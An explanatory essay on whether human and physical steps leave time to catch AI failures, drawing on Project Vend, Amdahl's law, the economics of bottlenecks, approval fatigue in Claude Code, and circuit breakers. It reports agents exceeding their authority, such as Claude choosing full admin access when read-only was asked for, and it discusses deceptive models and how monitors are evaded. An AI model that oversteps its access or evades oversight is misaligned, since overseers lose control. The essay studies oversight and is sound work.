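# How cloud labs, robots, agent payments and automated infrastructure reduce the physical and human steps that slow AI action

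## The argument that physical and human steps slow AI down

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Its actions begin as text, such as a search, a message, a line of code or an order form. For that text to move an object or start a chemical reaction, something outside the program has to respond, and this has usually involved a person. Some researchers who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe base part of their case on this dependence. They argue that an AI system that went wrong would still have to wait for people, equipment, money and permission, and that somebody would notice in the meantime. Remotely operated laboratories, robots, payment systems for agents and automated infrastructure now remove some of those waits, so the strength of the argument depends on which ones remain.

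### From a decision to a stocked shelf

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, put a version of Anthropic's Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first month, when the shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) covers the months after that, with newer models and better tools. Staff had a taste for tungsten cubes, and in the second phase an order for one would have gone roughly like this:

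1. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, searches the web for suppliers and compares prices and delivery times.
2. It quotes a price and sends a payment link, and the customer pays. (Human step.)
3. It checks with a person before buying, because Anthropic gave it no means of paying. (Human step.)
4. The supplier packs the cube and a carrier brings it to the office. (Human steps, probably several, all outside the experiment.)
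5. Somebody puts the cube on the shelf. (Human step.)

An action chain is a sequence of steps, like this one, that runs from an AI system's decision to its effect in the physical world. A human step is one that cannot proceed until a person does, approves or supplies something. Step 3 needs a person because Anthropic wanted a check on spending. This makes it a deliberate control, meaning a delay or check that somebody put in place to prevent harm. Step 5 is an incidental inefficiency, a delay that exists only because nobody has yet removed it. It needs a person because Claudius has no arms and nobody has supplied a robot.

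The first phase is weaker evidence about real supply chains than it looks. Claudius was told that people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee, but Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, and its email tool could not send real emails.

An episode from the second phase shows how the time a chain takes can let people stop a mistake. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and a second agent, Seymour Cash, which Anthropic had installed as its chief executive, were ready to agree to 65 cents a pound. Then another member of staff told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled it. The response window is the time between the moment a failure can be noticed and the moment its harm can no longer be prevented. Here it opened when the plan appeared in the office chat and would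 have closed once the deal was done. The person who caught the mistake seems to have been a bystander who knew some law, and nothing in the chain guaranteed that such a person would be reading the chat.

During the second phase, Claudius tried to hire a staff member as a security officer at $10 an hour, but a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone and that the wage was below California's minimum. Agents have since taken on hiring. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a shop and a café that Andon Labs runs with, in the words of its Lukas Petersson, zero human "decision-makers". When the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. People still do the physical work, and Andon Labs is the legal employer of the two people the agent hired at the shop.

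### The premises, and two claims that resemble them

The friction argument is the claim that physical and social obstacles to AI action leave people enough time to notice and correct an AI failure. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

- To do great harm in the physical world, an AI system needs physical means: materials, machines, energy, labour, and the money to obtain them.
- Those means pass through people and institutions.
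- People and institutions are slow.
- Therefore an AI failure leaves a long response window.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow without a further premise, that people carrying out or watching the steps will recognise a failure and have the power to stop it. If an agent orders ordinary-looking parts from a dozen suppliers over six months and every clerk sees a normal order, the delay may give nobody a chance to respond. The argument is also limited to harm done through the physical world, since stealing data or corrupting software may require no physical step by anyone but the victim.

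Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the most developed version of this argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Readers often confuse their argument with two related claims.

One argument is that the economy will adopt AI slowly. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* draws on the economist William Baumol's observation that when some sectors speed up and others don't, the slow ones limit overall growth. In its toy example, AI makes writing a hundred times faster but leaves construction unchanged, and the economy may only double because essays are a poor substitute for buildings. Law and politics also slow adoption. London still pays its Underground drivers nearly twice the national median, decades after engineers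 developed technology that could partly or fully replace them.

All this concerns averages across an economy, but a catastrophe needs only one chain of actions to be completed. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan base their forecast of slow labour-market effects on the speed of diffusion. For deliberate misuse, they instead consider whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, because an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. They do see friction for an attacker in the materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that a biological attack requires, and they want governments to strengthen the checks at those points, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Statistics on slow adoption are therefore of little use for estimating how long a response window would be.

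A related claim about science is that AI research itself will go slowly. The Gradient gives a hypothetical in which research consists of two tasks, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if AI summarised papers instantly, the time spent pipetting would still limit the pace of research. Narayanan and Kapoor add that hardware is costly and that AI researchers concentrate on fashionable ideas, which led them to neglect neural networks for decades. But their argument doesn't depend on these points, since they write that it applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Someone who expects rapid progress in AI research can still accept the friction argument.

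### Speed limits, and the gap between capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its social effect into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. They find limits on speed at every stage.

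The argument's main example for innovation is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, passed the best human players within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed companies to test on harder roads, which supplied better data. This took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

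They begin their discussion of diffusion with fields where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work they had collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the maltreatment of children, and most of these ran on simple statistical models that are decades old. Institutions have reason to be cautious about newer tools. The health-software company Epic built a system to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet spotted the illness. In other areas, habit slows adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

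The argument uses electrification as a historical precedent. The economist Paul David found that electric dynamos did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from switching to electricity until they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. The precedent has an obvious weakness as evidence for the friction argument, because the delay applied to electricity's economic gains and not to its dangers. A bare wire could kill a worker whether or not the factory had reorganised.

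The Knight First Amendment Institute essay addresses catastrophe most directly when it distinguishes capability from power. Capability is what a system can do, and power is the ability to modify one's environment. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that modern people have far more power than their ancestors did, with nearly the same biology, because they have better tools and knowledge. Loss of control over AI would then take two steps. Rising capability would give AI systems more power, and that power would lead to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can block the first step, so they work on making powerful systems well-intentioned. Narayanan and Kapoor want to block the first step. They argue that if a company sends a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignores traffic laws, the company will shut it down and redesign it long before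 trusting it with anything important.

An obvious objection is that a system could behave well in tests and badly once it has real power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and say AI also helps people detect it. Whether they are right matters a good deal to the friction argument, which relies on people noticing bad behavior at the human steps, because a deceptive system passes through those steps unnoticed.

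Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems". The words in brackets turn a forecast into a recommendation. If the limits hold partly because people choose to keep them, the argument offers no reassurance to a society that removes them. The guide describes the economic and safety arguments as largely separate, with the safety case resting mainly on the view that people can control AI without first giving it the right aims. Yet in a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan spoke of bottlenecks that delay AI's effects "both good and bad" by decades. The friction argument depends on this broader claim, for which the evidence is thinner, since sepsis tools and factory dynamos are cases of organisations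 deciding whether to adopt technology they were free to refuse.

### Human hands

An older form of the argument is about the need for physical experiments. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sketched how a superhuman AI might kill everyone. It would email DNA sequences to companies that ship back proteins, then persuade or bribe an unwitting person to mix them in a beaker, where the mixture would assemble itself into a microscopic factory. *Contra EY*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan assumes success without trial and error. It argues that new technology takes repeated failure in the physical world, and that until an AI has built its own machines, it remains "dependent on imperfect human hands" to run the tests.

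As evidence, the reply notes that the Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. mRNA vaccines took 36 years to go from first synthesis to mass manufacture. The reply also quotes a commenter who says that even highly automated factories make a fixed set of products, need physical adjustment to make others, and rely on people to load raw materials and test or finish the goods. A new chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to pass through an existing plant. The reply concludes that an AI would need people in its supply chain for at least 30 years.

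That number deserves little weight because the historical intervals combine necessary testing with delays from every other cause. The reply also excludes quick projects, such as the 45 days between the sequencing of the COVID virus and Moderna's first batch of vaccine, because they built on decades of earlier work, but an AI would start from that same work. The estimate therefore depends on how far a harmful plan would have to go beyond existing technology, and a plan that used known methods could take much less time.

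The two sides in this exchange agree more than they acknowledge. Yudkowsky's scenario also includes human steps, since a company makes the proteins and a person holds the beaker, but he assumes that neither understands what they are doing. A human step like this delays the AI by a few days without alerting anyone.

### What would weaken the argument

The response window would shrink if processes had fewer human steps, as with the café's hiring agent, if those steps were faster, or if people paid less attention to them. A cloud lab is a laboratory whose customers operate the instruments remotely by sending instructions over a network. In an autonomous lab, software also chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last. A mandate is a signed, machine-readable record of what a person has authorised an AI agent to buy and within what limits, so that one approval can cover many purchases.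 Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot or vehicle from a distance, keeps the human step but lets the person be anywhere. None of these can shorten a process below its physical floor, the part of its duration set by physics, chemistry or biology, such as the time bacteria take to divide.

It is harder to notice when reviewers stop paying attention, because the approval step stays in place. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when a person must approve every action of an AI system, either the person tends to approve actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins the business. The same problem appeared in Project Vend, where one AI agent, Seymour Cash, had to approve the financial decisions of another, Claudius. Seymour Cash granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same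 underlying model and shared many blind spots.

A more capable model does not by itself change the argument's premises. Between the two phases, Anthropic moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added tools. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but people still approved the purchases and filled the shelves. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that an AI breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. In 2025 they applied this even to AI that improves its own design. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, is slightly more guarded. He defends the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He still denies that any laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

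Capability matters indirectly, when it gives people a reason to hand over a step or helps a system persuade someone to let it past one. People will not let an agent recruit until it can conduct a passable interview. But a staff member told Claudius in 2025 that it could not employ people, and the café's agent could hire a barista in 2026 because Andon Labs had decided to let it.

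## How the time from decision to effect adds up

How much the response window shrinks when people hand over one step, such as hiring, depends on how long the other steps take. A small model with hypothetical numbers can illustrate this.

Suppose an AI system decides to have something made, and the finished object arrives ten days later. For seven of those days, the order waits for people to approve a payment, answer an email and load a machine. Physical processing takes two days and computing takes one. If the steps happen one after another, the total time is the sum of the time each step takes.

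| Change | Waiting for people | Physical processing | Computing | Total (days) | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Instant computing | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Waiting cut by 90% | 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Both | 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| No waiting, instant computing | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

An infinitely fast computer saves one day, while cutting the waiting by 90% saves 6.3. The last row is the physical floor.

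A 90% cut may not require anyone to work faster, because nearly all of a delay can be waiting. An approval that takes two minutes, for example, can sit in an inbox from Friday to Monday. Faster computing also matters more once the waiting has gone. The one day it saves is a tenth of the original process but more than a quarter of the shortened one.

### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists call this result Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. In a conference paper, Amdahl (1967) argued against the view that computers could now advance only by linking many processors together. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and this work seemed to require doing one step after another. He thought designers might cut that share by half but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. The whole machine could therefore run only five to seven times faster,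 however many processors handled the rest.

His paper contains no equations. In the form that people now use, if a fraction f of the total time becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows without limit, the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − f). Computing takes a tenth of the time in the ten-day process (f = 0.1), so faster computing can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Waiting takes seven tenths (f = 0.7), so making it ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or about 2.7.

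*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to AI-assisted hardware design, also with assumed figures. If writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time and AI does it 20 times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.235 times as fast, and no further improvement in that step could take it past 1.25 times. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI's most important number has never been measured*, applies the formula starting from the share of work that has to stay human. If that share is a quarter, the whole job can go at most four times as fast, and if it is a tenth, at most ten times. According to the essay, calculating this limit requires no knowledge of AI models.

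The calculation holds for a fixed human share, but people change that share whenever they hand over a step or stop insisting on a signature. Amdahl conceded that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, even though it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next. His law gives the limit for a process as it stands today, but it can't be used to predict how long the process will stay that way.

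Real processes also rarely run one step at a time. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that elapsed time depends on the critical path, the slowest sequence of dependent steps. If a supplier needs five days to make a part and a customs form needs three, and both can start on Monday, automating the form saves no time. When an effect requires several parallel tasks, the slowest one determines how long they take together. The Gradient quotes the economist Matt Clancy's comparison of invention to a class project in which the teacher lets nobody leave until everyone has finished.

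### The same bottleneck in economics

Economists use similar reasoning to estimate how much AI could raise growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat the economy's output as a combination of many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below one, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if output from some tasks is unlimited. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

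Three bottlenecks could prevent explosive economic growth. Some essential tasks may resist automation. New ideas may become harder for both people and machines to find. And natural laws may slow improvement in some tasks even after full automation. Computing speeds have risen about a hundred-billion-fold since the Second World War, while power plants have made modest gains in efficiency and face physical limits on how much heat they can turn into work. This third bottleneck is the economic counterpart of the physical limit on how short the time from decision to effect can be, and a superintelligence would face it too.

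Their models can also produce fast growth. In one version, incomes become infinite in a finite time if AI automates every task involved in producing new ideas. If tasks substitute for one another a little more easily, with an elasticity of exactly one, the same can happen before automation is complete.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a formula that brings this close to Amdahl's law. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and everything else stays as it was. With an elasticity of σ, output is multiplied by

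(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes 1/(1 − s). This has the same form as Amdahl's ceiling, with a share of spending in place of a share of time. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so making it infinitely productive would add about 2% to output. Doing the same for mental work that accounts for a third of GDP would add 50%. But the gain depends heavily on σ. When σ is one quarter, the gain from that third is only 14%, and when σ is three quarters, output more than triples. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which gives a gain of a little under 20%.

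In their growth simulations, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, Bayesian Investor objects mainly to the dates, expecting growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because automation will happen earlier. Both sides accept that bottlenecks matter but disagree about how long the important ones will last.

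In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) supposes that AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs. The number of new medicines would still depend on how quickly the US Food and Drug Administration approves them. Cowen argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI becomes more productive.

The argument so far concerns benefits, which need nearly every link in the chain to work. But Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging a single link can do great harm. His example is someone using a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Jones co-authored both of the growth models above, so this limit on the bottleneck argument comes from one of its main proponents.

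### Several routes to the same effect

A system may have several ways to produce a particular effect. It could order a component from any of a dozen suppliers, or hire a person to build one. Only one route has to work, so the fastest available route determines the time from decision to effect.

Suppose five routes to an effect each take 100 days, and then one supplier automates its ordering and production, cutting its route to five days. The average falls only to 81 days, but the shortest time to the effect falls by 95%. A survey could then accurately report that most suppliers still process orders by hand, but readers would learn very little from it about the response window.

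Closing the fast route restores the 100-day delay only if there is no other fast route. If a second supplier can deliver in six days, closing the first route adds only one day. This is a reason to apply controls across an industry, since the main effect of a check at one careful company is that the order moves to another supplier.

The calculation holds only if the system can find the fast route and that route leads to the same effect. An automated supplier of ordinary plastic parts doesn't speed up an order for a restricted chemical. A system trying to avoid notice might also choose a slow route with inattentive staff over a fast one with good fraud detection.

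### People as checks

So far people have appeared only as sources of delay, but the friction argument also needs them to notice things. Suppose that an action chain contains k human steps, and that at each one the person has a probability p of recognising a problem. If the steps are independent, meaning that a miss at one makes a miss at the next no more likely, the chance that everybody misses it is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one person catches it is therefore

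1 − (1 − p)^k

If a process has ten human steps, and the person at each step has a 20% chance of catching a problem, the chance that at least one of them catches it is 89%. If automation removes seven of those steps, the chance falls to 49%.

If all ten people remain but approval becomes routine, so that each catches only 2% of problems, the chance that at least one of them catches a given problem falls to 18%. That is slightly worse than having one person who catches a fifth of problems. The chain is also much less safe than the three-step one, even though it has more than three times as many checks.

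Automation can lower both numbers. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a firm deciding which steps of a job to give to AI. In one example, AI does two steps of a job fairly well and two badly. When the good and bad steps alternate, checking the AI's work costs too much and the firm uses no AI. When the two good steps are adjacent, one check can cover both, and using AI becomes worthwhile. A firm that can rearrange its work therefore has a reason to group the AI steps, which lowers k. As for p, a reviewer whose queue grows tenfold, as the drug regulator's would in Cowen's example, must either let cases wait longer or spend less time on each.

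AI systems can also make more attempts. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats human judgement as the part of a job that more AI agents cannot speed up, but notes that people can use the extra agents to take on more routine problems in the same time. If twenty harmful chains each have an 89% chance of being caught, there is about a 90% chance that at least one gets through, assuming nobody learns from the catches. In practice, the first catch might lead people to look for the other nineteen, and then more attempts would make the whole plan easier to discover.

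### Why the real chance of a catch is lower

The 89% is too high because people's mistakes are rarely independent. They read the same forms, have had the same training and believe the same plausible explanation. Suppose half of all harmful orders look odd, and each person has a 40% chance of spotting one of these. Nobody spots the other half, which look normal. Each person's average chance of catching a harmful order is still 20%. Ten people will catch nearly all of the odd orders, so the overall figure is just under 50%. A hundred more people of the same kind would not raise it above 50%.

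The same thing happens, usually less severely, whenever some problems are harder for every reviewer to see. Extra checks then mostly catch problems that somebody would have caught anyway. A second reviewer therefore adds most when they know something the first does not. In Project Vend, the two agents missed the same problems, and it took a person who knew some law to stop the onion contract.

### Time left after detection

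The formula also counts a catch on the last afternoon as a success. Sometimes it is one, because a person who withholds a signature stops that chain at once. But the person who notices may have no power to stop anything, or the system may already have other orders under way. Somebody then has to find the right official, persuade them and undo what has happened. A response succeeds only if

time left after detection > response time

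Suppose one person checks the ten-day process at midday each day, with a 20% chance of noticing a problem each time. Suppose also that a response takes four days, which is an assumption because measured response times vary a good deal. Only the first six checks leave enough time to respond, so the chance of catching a problem in time is 74%. If the process takes five days, with the same ten checks spread evenly through it, only the first two are early enough and the chance falls to 36%, even though there are as many checks and each is just as careful. In the 2.7-day version, even a problem noticed in the first minute is caught too late, because the response takes longer than the process.

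## Incidental inefficiencies and deliberate controls

Some of the seven days of waiting in the ten-day order are more likely to last than others. A firm that wants faster orders can buy software that answers email at once, and nobody outside the firm will mind. If it also drops the payment approval, its finance director, auditor or bank may object. A forecast of the response window therefore has to separate incidental inefficiencies, such as slow email replies, from deliberate controls, such as payment approval.

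### Who gains when a step disappears

A firm that removes an incidental inefficiency keeps the savings, and its competitors have to do the same or charge more. No law or contract prevents this, and the only limits are the price of the technology and the difficulty of installing it.

Removing a deliberate control can save time too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user's permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that an automated classifier will decide instead for most individual and team subscribers. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Among business customers who have adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more pieces of code for review. This may be because the busiest programmers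 switched first, but the figure still gives managers a reason to adopt auto mode.

A control is more likely to survive this pressure if somebody is responsible for it and would notice if it were gone, and if there is a penalty for skipping it. The pressure is greatest where the firm that drops a control doesn't pay for the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes how companies running garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries competed by cutting corners on safety until regulators made them bear the costs.

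Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar rules to work for AI. They also think commercial interest will lead companies to adopt much of the control needed, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, has the best safety results of the four companies they compare and is now ahead commercially. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

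Four companies are a small sample, and cars are a favourable case because the public soon knows which company built a self-driving car that hits someone. Customers and regulators can punish only the failures they can trace. If a supplier stops asking its customers questions and one of them misuses a purchase a year later, the supplier may never hear of it.

### A test for classing a step

Three questions help to class a step:

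- Who would object if it vanished? If a regulator, an insurer or a security officer would, it is probably a control.
- Did somebody design it against an adversary, meaning a person or system that is trying to get past it? A box on a form that asks for the purpose of an order will catch an honest mistake, but a liar can type anything.
- Does it fail closed? A step fails closed if the action stops when the step breaks down or nobody responds. It fails open if the action goes ahead anyway.

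The onion contract in Project Vend shows why the last question matters. The law against such contracts was a deliberate control, but it failed open because nothing in the shop's own systems applied it. The shop's purchase approval failed closed because Claudius could not pay without it.

When a manual step fails, the process often stops, even though nobody designed it to. If the person who stocks the shelves is ill, for example, new stock stays in its boxes. Software that takes over such a job will normally continue unless somebody has specified when it should stop, so automating the job removes the accidental stop.

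| Step | Who would object if it vanished | Designed against an adversary | If nobody responds | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the cube on the shelf | Nobody | No | The cube stays in its box | Incidental inefficiency |
| Approving Claudius's purchases | Anthropic | Mainly against overspending | No purchase | Deliberate control |
| Spending limit on a bank card | The cardholder and the bank | Yes, against thieves | The bank refuses the payment | Deliberate control |
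| Phone call to a supplier | Nobody, until something goes wrong | No | The order waits | Inefficiency that works as a check |

A phone call can be hard to classify as an inefficiency or a control because it may catch misuse even though nobody designed it to. For example, a salesperson at a chemical distributor that takes orders by telephone might call a customer back for a delivery address and discover that the customer, who claims to run a cleaning business, can't say what the solvent is for. The salesperson wasn't hired to catch misuse, and the distributor doesn't count the orders its salespeople query. If it moves to online ordering, its managers will see lower costs and faster deliveries, but they won't notice the lost check because suspicious orders that go unquestioned will look like any others.

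The call is an inefficiency on the test's first two questions, but in the earlier calculation it would count as a human step with some chance of catching a problem. That chance may have been low, since a determined buyer could prepare a more convincing story. Before automating, the distributor could check by asking the sales staff how often they turned somebody away and why. If they ever did, the new system can include the same question and hold the order until a person has read the answer.

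Such a replacement might work better than the original, because software can compare a customer's orders across months and branches. But someone must be responsible for it, or the next person to redesign the website will delete it as an unnecessary field.

### Controls that don't need constant approval

Narayanan and Kapoor expect approval of every action to turn into rubber-stamping, so they put more weight on methods that engineers already use in other complex systems.

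Least privilege means giving each person or program access only to what its task requires. An agent that restocks an office fridge could have a payment card that works only at grocery suppliers, and no access to the payroll. This limit adds no delay and doesn't need anyone to be watching when the agent acts, but somebody has to work out beforehand what the task needs. Agents can also choose broader access than the task requires. Anthropic describes an internal case in which somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and a classifier blocked it.

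A circuit breaker stops an operation automatically when some measurement passes a preset limit. In auto mode, for example, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks Claude three times in a row or twenty times in a session. Circuit breakers only work when something measurable goes out of range, so an agent that orders ordinary-looking parts from a dozen suppliers over six months would trip none of them.

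A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when the system malfunctions. For example, a heater might switch off when it loses contact with its controller. Designers must first identify a safe state, which is difficult for equipment that people depend on continuously. A ventilator, for instance, can't safely switch off while a patient needs it to breathe.

Reversibility means designing actions so that people can undo them, which lengthens the response window by moving its end later. If a bank holds a transfer for a day before completing it, the customer has a day to notice a mistake.

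Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's public API. Only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified the actions, and almost half were in software engineering, where programmers routinely restore earlier versions of their work. The share would probably be much higher for agents that mix chemicals or dispatch parcels.

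### How much attention people pay

An approval step can stop working while still appearing to work. Reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other evidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they are approving. Alarms can cause a similar problem for doctors, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Epic's sepsis tool overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

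Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Permission requests can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, while plans come up less often and users are more likely to think about them. Attention doesn't explain the whole gap, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval, and plans give people more to disagree with.

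Anthropic measured attention more directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

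Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain the low refusal rate at the start. Automation bias may be part of the reason, and so may the test environment, where testers had no code of their own to lose.

The results also suggest that adding a person to an automated check may achieve very little. By Anthropic's figures, the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it caught. People and software thus tended to overlook the same commands, and using both would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

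Anthropic was testing its own product to support a decision to change it, so independent replication would be valuable. The comparison also doesn't show that the classifier would withstand an adversary. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

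Many users had stopped approving individual actions before the default changed. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules permitted almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off entirely. As designed, the prompts blocked any action that wasn't approved, but the users they protected could remove them without anyone else's agreement.

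Some of this may be a change in how people supervise. In the autonomy study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of them, a share that passed 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when needed.

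Watching may be the better method for a programming agent that works for a few minutes on files its user can restore. It is less useful when an action takes effect before the person watching can react. It also seems hardest to keep up on complex tasks. In the public-interface data, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent is unsure what its user wants, but it doesn't protect against an agent that is hiding something, because the agent decides when to ask.

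### Putting friction back

People can also add delays to a process that has become too fast. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The official report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and its counterpart for futures markets records similar falls in many of the almost 8,000 shares and funds that traded that day.

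A fund manager's automated program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic Stop Logic control paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011).

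The contract was then at its lowest price of the day. After the pause, buyers returned and the price began to rise, although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. The regulators also date the start of the rebound to the pause in their slides on the crash (SEC, 2010).

The five-second pause needed no human approval. It gave other participants enough time to place new orders, and a longer human review might have added little. The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but an official advisory committee judged that the pause had worked well. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee worried five seconds might be too short if major news were moving the market.

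Authorities introduced further curbs after the crash, including new circuit breakers, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a model for regulating AI. The model fits best where all activity passes through a few exchanges that can halt it. It fits less well when orders are spread among a dozen suppliers, because there is no central point at which to stop them. The new rules also came only after the crash, which did less lasting damage than it might have because prices recovered.

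Legislators can go further and require a human step. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed such a law on 30 September 2026, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Under the statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline an employee from 1 July 2027. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the system's output, the employer may not use it.

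This is a better defence against rubber-stamping than a required signature, because the reviewer has to find support for the decision. On paper, a lack of evidence also counts against the employer. Once somebody has shown that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system. But the civil penalty is $500 per violation, so a company that dismissed 100 people without a proper review might owe $50,000. That could be less than the reviews would have cost, although punitive damages can also be sought in a civil action.

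Newsom vetoed an earlier version of the law in 2025, complaining that it burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Under the law he later signed, an agent like the one that hired a barista for Andon Labs could recruit staff in California without human review, but it couldn't dismiss them on its own.

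California has taken a similar approach to medicine. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*, AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

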